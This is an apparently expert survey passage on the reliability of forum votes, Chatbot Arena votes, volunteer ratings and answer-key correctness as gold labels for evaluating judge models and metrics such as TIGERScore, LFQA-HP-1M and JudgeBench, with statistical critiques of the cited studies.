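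The average of 68% depends on which pairs the researchers chose. They left out pairs of low-scoring images, which test players found too hard to judge, and had few pairs with very large score differences. Many players came from a subreddit about web games, so their tastes may have differed from those of the original voters. Players also often disagreed. Only about 10% of pairs had an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) above 0.40. Reddit scores matched the players' majority choice about 60% of the time when players disagreed most and 75% when they agreed most.

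Low agreement makes 68% hard to interpret, because no measure can predict a preference that people do not share. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, address this by expressing a predictor's value as a number of people. They measure how well the predictor matches the choices of individual raters, then how well panels of one, two, three or more other raters match the same choices. Larger panels do better, and the predictor's rater equivalence is the size of the panel that performs as well as it does.

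Reddit scores matched individual players' preferences much less well than they matched the majority's. Glenski and colleagues found that a single player preferred the higher-scoring image only 54% of the time. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because players disagree so often, and rater equivalence would show how much by comparing the votes with panels of other players. If a forum's votes were only as informative as two or three people's ratings, a researcher who needs gold scores for a few hundred pairs could do as well by asking a few independent raters. However, the game used pictures, and its results may not hold for long answers, which take more effort to read and can be factually wrong.

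Rosset and colleagues argue that upvotes generally track an answer's usefulness, though they acknowledge that popular answers can become more popular regardless of their quality, and that position and presentation influence voters. For each of 134 Stack Exchange questions, they had annotators compare the top-voted human answer with the worst one. The annotators preferred the top-voted answer 79% of the time. This supports their claim, but only for the widest gap in votes that each question offered. Agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

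Some of the disagreement came from the annotators' mistakes. Rosset and colleagues had ChatGPT write answers using web searches and then corrupt the facts in them. The annotators preferred the original answer only 74.5% of the time, so they will also sometimes have rejected an answer that voters were right to favour.

### LFQA-HP-1M

The largest collection of such pairs for long-form question answering (LFQA) dates from February 2026. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, combined three sources:

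- SHP-2, with about 4.8 million answers to 900,000 questions and other prompts, in 129 subject areas
- Chatbot Arena, with 33,000 conversations in which users chose between two models' replies, plus 3,300 expert judgements
- LFQA Eval, with about 17,000 human comparisons of long answers, some by experts

Many prompts in SHP-2 and Chatbot Arena are not long-form questions, so the team had to define the term. In the final definition, a long-form question expresses a single, well-defined need for information and calls for a detailed answer of several sentences, grounded in facts or reasoning. It excludes requests for personal advice, opinions, recommendations or creative writing, as well as questions that can be answered with a single fact or a yes or no.

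Five annotators who had not written the paper tested a first version of the definition of a long-form question on 100 questions. The team revised it after their feedback and tested it on another 100, choosing longer and harder ones. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.65 in the first round and 0.55 in the second. Even with a detailed definition, the annotators often disagreed about whether a question was long-form.

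The team then had Llama-4, an open model from Meta, apply the definition to all 900,000 prompts. On the second 100 questions, a majority of annotators agreed with about 92% of the model's long-form labels, but the model found only 59% of the questions they considered long-form. GPT-4o did slightly better on both measures but cost 50 to 60 times as much. To save more money, the team gave Llama-4 ten questions at a time. They kept only the answers to which it assigned a probability of 100%.

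As a further check, Jahan and colleagues ran the filter on 24,331 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Llama-4 was fully confident about 20,048 of them and classified 96% of those as long-form. They report this figure as the filter's accuracy, which is correct only if every question on that subreddit is long-form.

The result was 1.3 million pairs on 300,000 questions. At least about 96% of them come from SHP-2, whose labels researchers derived from votes and posting times, not from people comparing the two answers. Chatbot Arena and LFQA Eval together would account for only about 53,000 pairs, or 4% of the total, even if the filter removed none of theirs. The abstract nevertheless describes the whole set as "human pairwise preference annotations", which suggests that people compared the answers in every pair.

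To test judge models, the team drew a smaller sample of about 5,070 answer pairs, with 750 from Chatbot Arena, 750 from LFQA Eval and the rest from SHP-2. They asked each model three times which of two answers to a question people would prefer, and took the majority choice. They also trained a logistic regression on nine features of the two answers: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality.

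| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with definitions of the nine features | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o | 0.694 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.684 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.683 |
| Linear model on nine features | 0.683 |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the sample | 0.664 |

The gap between GPT-4o and the linear model is 0.012, about one standard error on a test set of 1,400 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o is better. Jahan and colleagues describe the test set as 15% of the sample, or about 760 pairs, but elsewhere give its size as 1,416, which fits their error counts better.

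Language models scored most of the nine features, including coherence and completeness, which had the largest weights, so the result doesn't show that simple text statistics can replace a language model. The linear model combined the feature scores and, unlike GPT-4o, had learned how to weight them from about 3,500 labelled pairs. Factuality had a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.59 for coherence. Either voters reward clear organisation much more than accuracy, or the automatic factuality score was too inaccurate to detect what voters noticed.

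Relevance had a negative weight, but it probably overlaps so much with coherence and completeness that its separate weight has little meaning. The negative weight is therefore not good evidence that people prefer less relevant answers.

The judge models had other weaknesses. When comparing three answers in pairs, Gemini gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) in 15% of cases, Llama-4 in 12% and GPT-4o in 5%. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama-4 by about 2 percentage points and barely affected GPT-4o. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human label, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Small misspellings in important words reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10%. All these models were old by late 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

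### Weak judges or noisy votes

An accuracy of 0.69 could mean that the judges are poor or that many of the labels are wrong. Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong at random, and that a judge picks the truly better answer with probability a. The judge agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Several combinations produce an observed accuracy of 0.69:

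| Share of wrong labels | Judge's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.88 |
| 31% | 1.00 |

GuessTheKarma shows that the bottom rows are realistic. A perfect predictor of the majority's taste would have agreed with Reddit scores on only 68% of those image pairs. The closeness to 0.69 is a coincidence, but the result shows how an excellent metric could look mediocre when votes are used as the reference judgements.

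More training data does not seem to improve vote prediction much. Kumar and colleagues trained reward models, which learn to give preferred answers higher scores, on up to 707,000 vote pairs per topic. Although the pairs had already passed the two-to-one filter, accuracy on new pairs was only 63% to 66%. Telling the model which subreddit a pair came from added at most 1.2 percentage points, so differences in taste between communities explain little of the error. But these models used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is weak by 2026 standards, so stronger models may predict votes somewhat better.

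Rosset and colleagues found one case of very high agreement with votes, in which GPT-4 matched the votes on 94% of the 134 pairs of top-voted and worst answers, compared with 79% for the annotators. The labels on such extreme pairs must therefore be fairly consistent. GPT-4 may also have been trained on the Stack Exchange pages, as Rosset and colleagues note, and those pages show which answers were popular.

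The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. Resnick and colleagues show how much this assumption matters. If 90% of labels are right, a perfect classifier agrees with 90% of them, but so does a classifier with a true accuracy of only 80% if it reproduces every wrong label and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of the items. If judges and voters are both too easily impressed by confident prose, part of the 0.69 comes from shared mistakes.

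Noisy votes probably account for a large part of the ceiling, but nobody knows how large. Jahan and colleagues do not report how often fresh human raters agree with their labels, which would settle the question. If several independent raters agreed with each other on 85% of pairs, agreement with the votes on only 70% would show that the votes were the problem, while agreement on 85% would point to the judges. Jahan and colleagues also pool their results across sources, although 30% of the sample comes from direct comparisons rather than votes. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups would be a first step.

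Random noise in the votes does not favour one metric over another, but a systematic preference among voters can.

### Which answers voters reward

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (September 2026), Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes replies from Reddit comments. As part of the audit, they collected 14.7 million comments from 337,690 threads and used comments from these threads to study how a comment's rank by vote score within its thread relates to ten features of its language. Comparing comments within a thread removes differences in topic and traffic.

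Voters favoured formal writing. They marked down cheerful writing and accounts of personal experience. They very slightly favoured toxic comments and negative emotion, with coefficients of 0.011 and 0.016 on a scale where a comment's rank runs from 0 to 1. The study is observational, so it cannot show that formality itself attracts votes. People who write formally may also know more or reply sooner.

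If voters do reward formality for its own sake, a metric that also favors formality will do well on vote pairs without being better at judging answers. The voters' preference would also be a poor guide for some questions, such as what a medical treatment feels like, where the most useful reply may come from a person who describes having had it.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes elicited judgements, which researchers get by asking raters to compare texts, from found judgements, which they observe in the world, such as votes, prizes and editors' decisions. Found judgements are plentiful and have real consequences, but they reflect the circumstances in which people judged as well as the quality of the text. The paper's dataset, CreativePreferences, holds 317 million found judgements on 2.8 million texts,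 including answer votes from three Stack Exchange forums on programming, mathematics and law.

They use three tests to separate signs of quality from spurious signals:

- A channel test checks whether a feature reflects something outside the text, such as the time of day when the author posted it. One version scrambles the text and checks whether a model can still predict the votes.
- A path test checks whether a feature predicts votes only because it goes along with something else. Horror prompts may attract both first-person stories and more upvotes, for example, without first-person writing being better.
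- A language model then reviews each remaining feature and decides whether it concerns the quality of the work or only its context.

The team planted false signals in the data, such as a footnote mark on 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the tests detected all of them. The team removes a spurious signal by deleting it from the text, comparing only texts that share it, or subtracting its estimated effect from the model's score.

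For votes on short stories, a model's AUC fell from 0.79 towards 0.73 as the corrections removed up to 70 spurious signals. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Since guessing would give 0.5, roughly a fifth of the model's apparent ability to predict readers' preferences came from something other than the quality of the stories. A metric trained or tuned on raw votes could gain a similar false advantage.

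Controlling for a signal such as length can also remove real differences in quality. If longer answers are often better because they explain more, comparing only answers of equal length discards that difference. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls change what the labels measure. Researchers who apply them should report results with and without them.

The team also compared a model trained on the texts and votes with one given only scores on criteria that people can put into words. For short stories, the second model reached an AUC of about 0.67. Across the dataset, stated criteria captured the least of people's shared preferences when the labels came from community votes, and the most when experts had picked the best works. A metric based on a written list of criteria may therefore score lower against votes than against expert choices, even if it applies them perfectly.

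Forum approval can also have little to do with correctness. On the Stack Exchange mathematics forum, automatic checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the questioner accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Criteria such as whether the argument was brief, clear and free of gaps reached about 0.65. The checks were crude, so the result does not prove that questioners ignore errors, but it is a reason not to treat acceptance as proof that an answer is right.

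### From human answers to model outputs

Even perfectly fair votes would be an imperfect test, because people wrote most of the answers in these datasets, while researchers usually want a metric for text that models wrote. The two kinds of text differ in style. Goyal and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the Reddit comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but only 0.06% of its own replies. For the same questions, the figures were 0.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.9% for GPT-5. If a metric does well on forum pairs partly because it marks down personal anecdotes, that will help it little on model outputs. Forum pairs also contain few of the fluent but made-up claims that a metric for model outputs has to catch.

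Rosset and colleagues found evidence that votes may not predict how people judge answers written by language models. They trained a model with 220 million parameters on Stack Exchange votes alone, then tested it on pairs of answers that language models had written to 500 difficult research questions. At least three annotators judged each pair. The model's choice matched the annotators' majority on only 38% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Annotators preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, but the model's choices matched theirs on only 28% of those pairs. On average, the model ranked answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, above those from every newer system.

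The model scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because it had learned features associated with popularity among human answers but with poor quality among model answers. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to differences in style, noise in the votes, and a lack of irrelevant Stack Exchange answers to train on.

They improved it by adding training pairs ranked according to principles they call axioms. An answer to the question should beat an answer to a related question. An answer written with relevant evidence should beat one written without evidence or with irrelevant evidence. A combination of the two most popular answers should beat the less popular ones. With these pairs added to the votes, a model of the same size agreed with the annotators 67% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4.

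*WorldPM* reports contrary evidence. Its models also learned from Stack Exchange votes, and they did better than chance on tests that consist mainly of model outputs. A model trained on pairs of answers whose scores differed by only one or two points reached 63% on PPE-Human, which uses people's choices between chatbot replies, and 80% on RewardBench, a general test of preference models. Pairs with larger score differences were no more useful for training.

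That last result is compatible with GuessTheKarma, even though only large differences in score were informative there, because a model can average out random errors over a very large number of training pairs. A researcher testing a metric on a thousand pairs can average out far less of this error, and so still benefits from choosing pairs with a clear difference in votes.

The contrast between the two studies suggests that votes contain preferences that apply to model outputs, but that a small model may learn the style of popular human answers instead. Neither study tests whether the metric that ranks first on forum pairs also ranks first on model outputs, which is what matters when votes serve as reference judgements. Researchers still rely on the human-written pairs. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (September 2026) uses both SHP and Stack Exchange votes, though it studies how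 models learn from human answers and does not test metrics.

The sample from LFQA-HP-1M contains about 3,570 forum pairs and 750 pairs of model replies from Chatbot Arena, so researchers could use it to test directly whether forum votes can serve as reference judgements for model outputs. If several metrics ranked in the same order on both sets, researchers would have some reason to trust the votes for this purpose.

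## Volunteer ratings of model outputs

Some volunteers rate the outputs of language models directly, by scoring them one at a time or choosing between two, whereas forum users mostly vote on answers that people wrote. Researchers who use ratings of model outputs still need to know who the raters were, what they judged, and how much they agreed.

### TIGERScore's instruction-following ratings

TIGERScore's instruction-following test has 4,500 outputs, produced by nine systems on 500 prompts from the LIMA and AlpacaEval collections. Jiang and colleagues describe the gold scores in a single sentence, as human ratings from the Hugging Face community. They don't name the rated dataset in the paper or in the README of their code repository.

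It is also unclear where the outputs came from. Jiang and colleagues list LIMA and AlpacaEval among the test sets for which they generated outputs themselves, but existing community ratings could apply only to earlier outputs. Either volunteers rated the team's new outputs, or the team took both outputs and ratings from someone else's dataset.

Readers can't check who the raters were or what instructions they followed. A volunteer who can't program may give a high score to code that doesn't run. The paper also doesn't give the rating scale, the number of people who rated each output or how often they agreed, so the reliability of the reference ratings is unknown.

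The published correlations set a lower limit on the reliability of the ratings. GPT-4's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the ratings. If the noise in the ratings is random, an observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, so the reliability must be at least 0.60², or 0.36. If it were exactly 0.36, GPT-4's scores would correlate perfectly with the noise-free ratings, and all the disagreement with the raters would be noise. If it were 0.90, that correlation would be about 0.63, and most of the disagreement would be real.

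The missing details matter more because GPT-3.5 had a Pearson correlation of only 0.15 with the ratings, about half that of BLEU, a word-overlap metric (0.29). GPT-3.5 may have been a poor judge, or the raters may have rewarded something that word overlap happens to capture. Reading a sample of the ratings would help decide between these explanations.

The training and test prompts may also overlap. TIGERScore's training data included examples built from LIMA and AlpacaFarm. AlpacaEval is a simplified version of AlpacaFarm's evaluation set, according to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, a software index.

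### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into labels

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, documents its procedure much better. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four verdicts: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of the conversations in English. By the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared in 2025, the total had passed 3 million votes.

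The operators remove conversations that mention a model or company by name, since these could reveal which model is which. They then estimate each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths, s:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Researchers can test a metric by treating each vote for A or B as a pairwise label, as with forum votes. They can also average the metric's results for each model and compare the resulting ranking with the Arena's.

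Individual votes have two limitations. First, many have no winner. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were votes that both answers were bad. Researchers who keep only the votes with a winner lose more than a third of the data, including many of the closest comparisons. Second, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the answers, so the votes alone cannot show whether someone else would have agreed.

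Researchers began reusing the votes almost immediately. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) sampled 3,000 votes from 2,114 internet addresses and measured how often judge models agreed with them, both with and without ties. Other researchers have used Arena votes to test judges of long answers, as in LFQA-HP-1M. Developers of automatic benchmarks such as AlpacaEval often use the second method, checking their model rankings against the Arena's.

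### Agreement between voters and experts

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge the same battles. The students did not know which models had written the answers and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, using a search engine to check facts. The sample had 160 battles pitting GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B, a much weaker open model, and 160 against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

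Voters agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, and the students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and most of the disagreement between students to prompts with no single right answer.

These percentages look better than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Against Llama, it won 81.2% of the time according to the voters and 89.4% according to the first student. Even if their choices in individual battles were unrelated, two judges with these win rates would agree in

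0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 75%

of battles. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Observed agreement | Expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and student 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and student 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Student 1 and student 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and student 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
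| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and student 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Student 1 and student 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

The expected values are rough because Chiang and colleagues do not explain how they counted ties. Each observed figure also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Still, in the Llama battles the voters and students seem to have agreed on little except that GPT-4-Turbo was usually better. That is enough to rank the two models, but it is weak support for using single votes to test whether a metric can recognise when the weaker model gave the better answer.

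The battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo give more support, with agreement 7 and 12 points above the expected values. The students agreed with each other only slightly more than expected on these battles, so part of the difficulty comes from the prompts rather than the voters.

### Length, formatting and confident wording

A voter who can't easily check an answer may judge it by its style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that assertive wording made raters less likely to notice factual errors. They used models that are now old, but the finding is about raters, and newer models also write confidently when they are wrong.

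Researchers can estimate the effect of style by adding it to the Bradley–Terry model. If d is the difference in length between the two answers and b is the strength of voters' preference for length, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b·d))

Fitting this model to many votes gives estimates of both the strengths and b. With d set to zero, the fitted model then predicts how often A would win if the answers were equally long. If s_A − s_B is 0.4 and A's extra length adds another 0.4, A wins 69% of its battles but would win only 60% at equal length. Chatbot Arena's operators introduced such a correction in 2024, with terms also for headings, lists and bold text, and found that length had the largest effect.

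As with forum votes, controlling for length can remove real differences in quality. The correction also adjusts the models' estimated strengths but not the individual votes, so it does not help a researcher who tests a metric on those votes. That researcher can check whether the metric beats a rule that always picks the longer answer, and whether it still predicts the winner when the two answers have similar lengths.

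The subject of the prompt probably affects how much style matters. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. When two models give equally good recommendations, a vote has to depend on taste or presentation. A metric can therefore look better or worse depending on what users asked.

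### Who votes, and how their standards change

Chiang and colleagues expected the Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Chen and colleagues found that voting was concentrated, with the most active 1% of voter identifiers accounting for 22% of the votes they studied. These identifiers come from network addresses, so each may represent several people.

Some users do not vote seriously. Chiang and colleagues tested a method that flags users whose votes differ from the usual pattern for the same pair of models. They tried it on 25 normal users and 25 who typed nonsense or repeated the same message many times. At the stricter setting, it caught 13 of the 25 abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal user.

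Model developers can also influence the rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues criticised the Arena for letting some developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Publishing only the best result inflates scores even if every vote is honest. If ten versions are equally strong and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate will be about 15 points too high on average. This matters for researchers who compare a metric's ranking of models with the Arena's. It matters less for tests on single votes, because it does not change who won any individual battle.

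The rankings can also depend on very few votes. Chen and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which removing a handful of preferences changed which model came first.

Chen and colleagues' main finding, which concerns voters' standards, is that voters called both outputs bad more often over time, even though the models did not change. The study covered 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

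Individual voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote, so the rise did not come only from new users with higher standards. The public data do not include the text of the prompts, so harder prompts may still explain part of the rise. But controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty and for conversation length reduced the estimate only to 1.57.

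Preferences between models were much steadier. Among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share fell in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes, but did not change in 2024. Researchers can therefore combine 2024 pairwise labels from different months with some confidence, but they should not treat a "both are bad" vote from May 2023 as equivalent to one from August 2024.

Chen and colleagues corrected for the change by estimating the average shift in each month from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracting it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. TIGERScore's community ratings may have a similar problem if volunteers scored the outputs individually over a long period, but the paper gives no dates.

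### Label sets made for testing judges

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by choosing the outputs and instructing the raters themselves. AlpacaEval comes with 20,000 human preferences, including four people's judgements on each of 650 examples, so anyone can calculate how well its raters agreed.

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares judge models on four smaller sets. Two come from LLMBar. According to a copy of the LLMBar README on Ecosyste.ms, one output in each pair follows the instruction and the other departs from it. The LLMBar team examined and edited the examples. MTBench contains graduate students' judgements of conversations, and InstruSum contains people's comparisons of summaries written to a specific request. The InstruSum set shows perfect agreement because Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all the raters agreed.

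One of their examples shows why such labels can differ from general preferences. The instruction asks for the most common word in a sentence in which "from", "a" and "perspective" each appear twice. One output lists those three words. The other says in a complete sentence that the most common word is "humans", which appears only once. A hurried voter might prefer the complete sentence, but a rater who checks the outputs against the instruction has to prefer the list.

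Liu and colleagues tested 15 protocols, or ways of prompting a model to judge, with 25 open models. They also compared the prompts behind three popular benchmarks with a prompt that only asks which output is better. The table gives the accuracy of each prompt with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024.

| Label set | Pairs | Rater agreement | Simple prompt | Arena-Hard | WildBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
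| LLMBar-Natural | 100 | 90% | 97.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 319 | 95% | 84.5% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 70.2% |
| MTBench | 200 | 81% | 79.8% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| InstruSum | 411 | 100% | 81.3% | 75.4% | 73.7% | 76.5% |

The simple prompt comes last on MTBench and first on the other three sets. It trails on MTBench by only 3 to 4 points on 200 pairs, which could be partly chance, and with the 25 open models only the Arena-Hard prompt did better there. But the simple prompt's 14-point lead over AlpacaEval's on LLMBar-Adversarial is too large to dismiss. A researcher who had only MTBench could easily have chosen the prompt that is worst at detecting failures to follow instructions.

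Rankings of all 375 combinations of model and protocol seem fairly consistent across sets, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.94 between LLMBar-Natural and MTBench and 0.63 between LLMBar-Adversarial and MTBench. However, the combinations range from almost random guessing to more than 80% accuracy, and differences that large appear on any set, so they inflate the correlation just as very weak systems do.

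Averaging each protocol's accuracy over the 25 models removes most of that effect. The averages that Liu and colleagues report give a correlation of about 0.4 between the rankings of the 15 protocols on LLMBar-Natural and MTBench, and about −0.1 between their rankings on LLMBar-Adversarial and MTBench. Some protocols are nearly tied, so their order is partly random. But one protocol, which asks the model to compare the outputs on several aspects separately, had the highest average accuracy on both LLMBar-Natural and MTBench and the second lowest on LLMBar-Adversarial, where its 42% was worse than guessing.

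So the choice of label set matters little when researchers compare a strong judge with a very weak one, but a lot when they compare two good methods. Instruction-following metrics need testing on at least one set labelled for general preference and one labelled for strict compliance, with the results reported separately. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may avoid LLMBar's traps easily.

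All four sets consist of pairs, so they are a poor test of whether a metric such as TIGERScore gives sensible scores to single outputs. Collections of individual ratings can be used instead. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses absolute ratings on several dimensions, and Stanford AIMS's *Tulu Human Evaluation* contains judgements of whether four models' answers to 332 prompts were acceptable.

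Raters can also judge correctness alone. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected three judgements of each of 1,200 answers to questions on finance, mathematics and reasoning. Financial professionals judged the finance answers, and the raters marked an answer wrong if any part was wrong. Even with this strict rule, all three raters gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers, and the team discarded 14% as ambiguous.

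The team then tested five leading reward models on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Some did no better at picking the correct answer than simple measures of word overlap with an expert's reference answer. The overlap measures had an advantage because the reward models were not given the reference, but the result still shows that a model can predict preferences well and be poor at identifying correct answers.

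## Correct answers as a preference signal

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, so researchers can label solutions without human ratings. They have one or more models solve a set of problems, extract the final answer from each solution and compare it with the answer key. A solution gets 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. These accuracy labels serve as the gold scores.

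For TIGERScore's maths test, Jiang and colleagues labelled 2,638 solutions this way, two for each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The paper does not name the two systems that wrote them or report how many were correct, and both details affect what the results mean.

Suppose one system solves 60% of the problems and the other solves 30%. If researchers compare only solutions to the same problem, they can use just the problems that exactly one system solved. If the systems' successes were independent, that would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the problems, or about 710. The real number would probably be lower, because systems tend to succeed on the same easy problems and fail on the same hard ones.

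Pooling all the solutions keeps the whole test set, but it lets a metric do well without checking any answers. With these two systems, a metric that identified the stronger system by its style and gave its solutions 1 and the other system's 0 would have a tau-b of 0.30. The larger TIGERScore model reached only 0.22, so correlations of this size are weak evidence that a metric can find mathematical mistakes.

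The team also ran TIGERScore on GSM8K's own reference solutions, nearly all of which should be free of errors. The larger model rated only 25% of them error-free and took at least 2 points off each of the others.

### Why a perfect metric may score only 0.71

Ties between accuracy labels, which make up at least half of all pairs of solutions, set a ceiling on tau-b for any metric with finer scores. Suppose that a share p of n solutions is correct. There are about n²/2 pairs, of which n²p(1 − p) contain one correct and one incorrect solution. A perfect metric that never gives two solutions the same score orders all these mixed pairs correctly, and every other pair is tied only in the gold. So C = n²p(1 − p), D and T₂ are 0, C + T₁ = n²/2, and

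tau-b = C / √[(C + T₁) × C] = √[C / (C + T₁)] ≈ √[2p(1 − p)]

A metric that outputs only "right" or "wrong" can reach a tau-b of 1, because it ties exactly the pairs that the gold ties. TIGERScore's format falls between this and a metric that gives every solution a different score. If it worked perfectly, it would give every correct solution 0 and every incorrect solution a penalty. Its maximum tau-b would then be √[2p / (1 + p)], where p is the proportion of correct solutions, assuming that no two incorrect solutions got the same penalty.

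The table shows the tau-b of three metrics that all separate correct from incorrect solutions perfectly:

| Share of solutions correct | Never ties | 0 for correct solutions, varied penalties for the rest | Only "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1 |

Tau-b can rank a worse metric above a better one. When half the solutions are correct, a yes-or-no checker that misjudges one solution in ten, equally often in both directions, has a tau-b of 0.80, which is higher than that of a perfect metric with finer scores.

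AUC, the chance that a metric scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, does not have this problem. It uses only the mixed pairs and gives half credit for ties, so all three perfect metrics get 1. For a metric that never ties, the two measures are related by

tau-b ≈ (2 × AUC − 1) × √[2p(1 − p)]

BERTScore, which rarely gives two solutions the same score, had a tau of 0.094 in the TIGERScore experiment. Its AUC was therefore about 0.57 if half the solutions were correct and 0.58 if a fifth were, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

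### How the answer key can leak

A metric that is given the correct answers can infer the accuracy labels without evaluating the mathematics. On TIGERScore's maths test, GPT-3.5 scored 0.586 with the correct solutions in its prompt, while GPT-4 scored 0.466.

Jiang and colleagues list GPT-3.5 as a reference-based metric in their baselines section and say that they prompted it with the templates they had used to create training data. The maths template contains the problem, the correct solution, the solution under test and a request for all the errors. They list GPT-4 as reference-free and do not print its prompt. But the results table groups both models as "GPT-based metrics" and labels both "zero-shot". A reader who looks only at the table will conclude that GPT-3.5 was better at checking mathematics.

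GPT-3.5 was much worse at solving these problems. *GSM-Plus* (2024) reports that it answered 74% of GSM8K correctly, compared with 93% for GPT-4. A simple metric would have GPT-4 solve each problem and mark a solution right only if the final answers matched. With half the solutions correct, this metric would have had a tau-b of around 0.9. GPT-4's tau-b of 0.466 is therefore probably due more to the prompt or the scoring format than to its mathematical ability.

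Access to the correct solution helps only a metric that can use it. BLEU, BERTScore and COMET-22 all receive the reference solution, but their tau values were 0.17, 0.09 and −0.05. They compare the wording of whole solutions, and a wrong final number barely changes the wording. Researchers should still report metrics that receive the reference solution separately from those that do not.

A judge model can also learn the answers in training. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *JudgeBench* that the best models scored up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. They attribute this to widespread training on the same data.

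### Pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Researchers can avoid the ceiling on tau-b by turning accuracy labels into preference pairs. They sample several answers to a question, choose a right one and a wrong one, and check whether the metric ranks the right one higher. Each pair has exactly one right answer, so a perfect metric scores 100%.

JudgeBench contains 350 such pairs, with 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept those it got right only some of the time. Since the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

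Judge models see each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0%, but Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for random guessing. That figure is correct for reward models, which score each answer separately, regardless of order. Using 50% as the baseline for both kinds of metric makes judge models look worse than they are.

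The best judge in the paper, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, scored 81%. GPT-4o scored 57% with the same prompt. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Differences within a subject should be interpreted cautiously, because a score of 75% on 56 maths pairs has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

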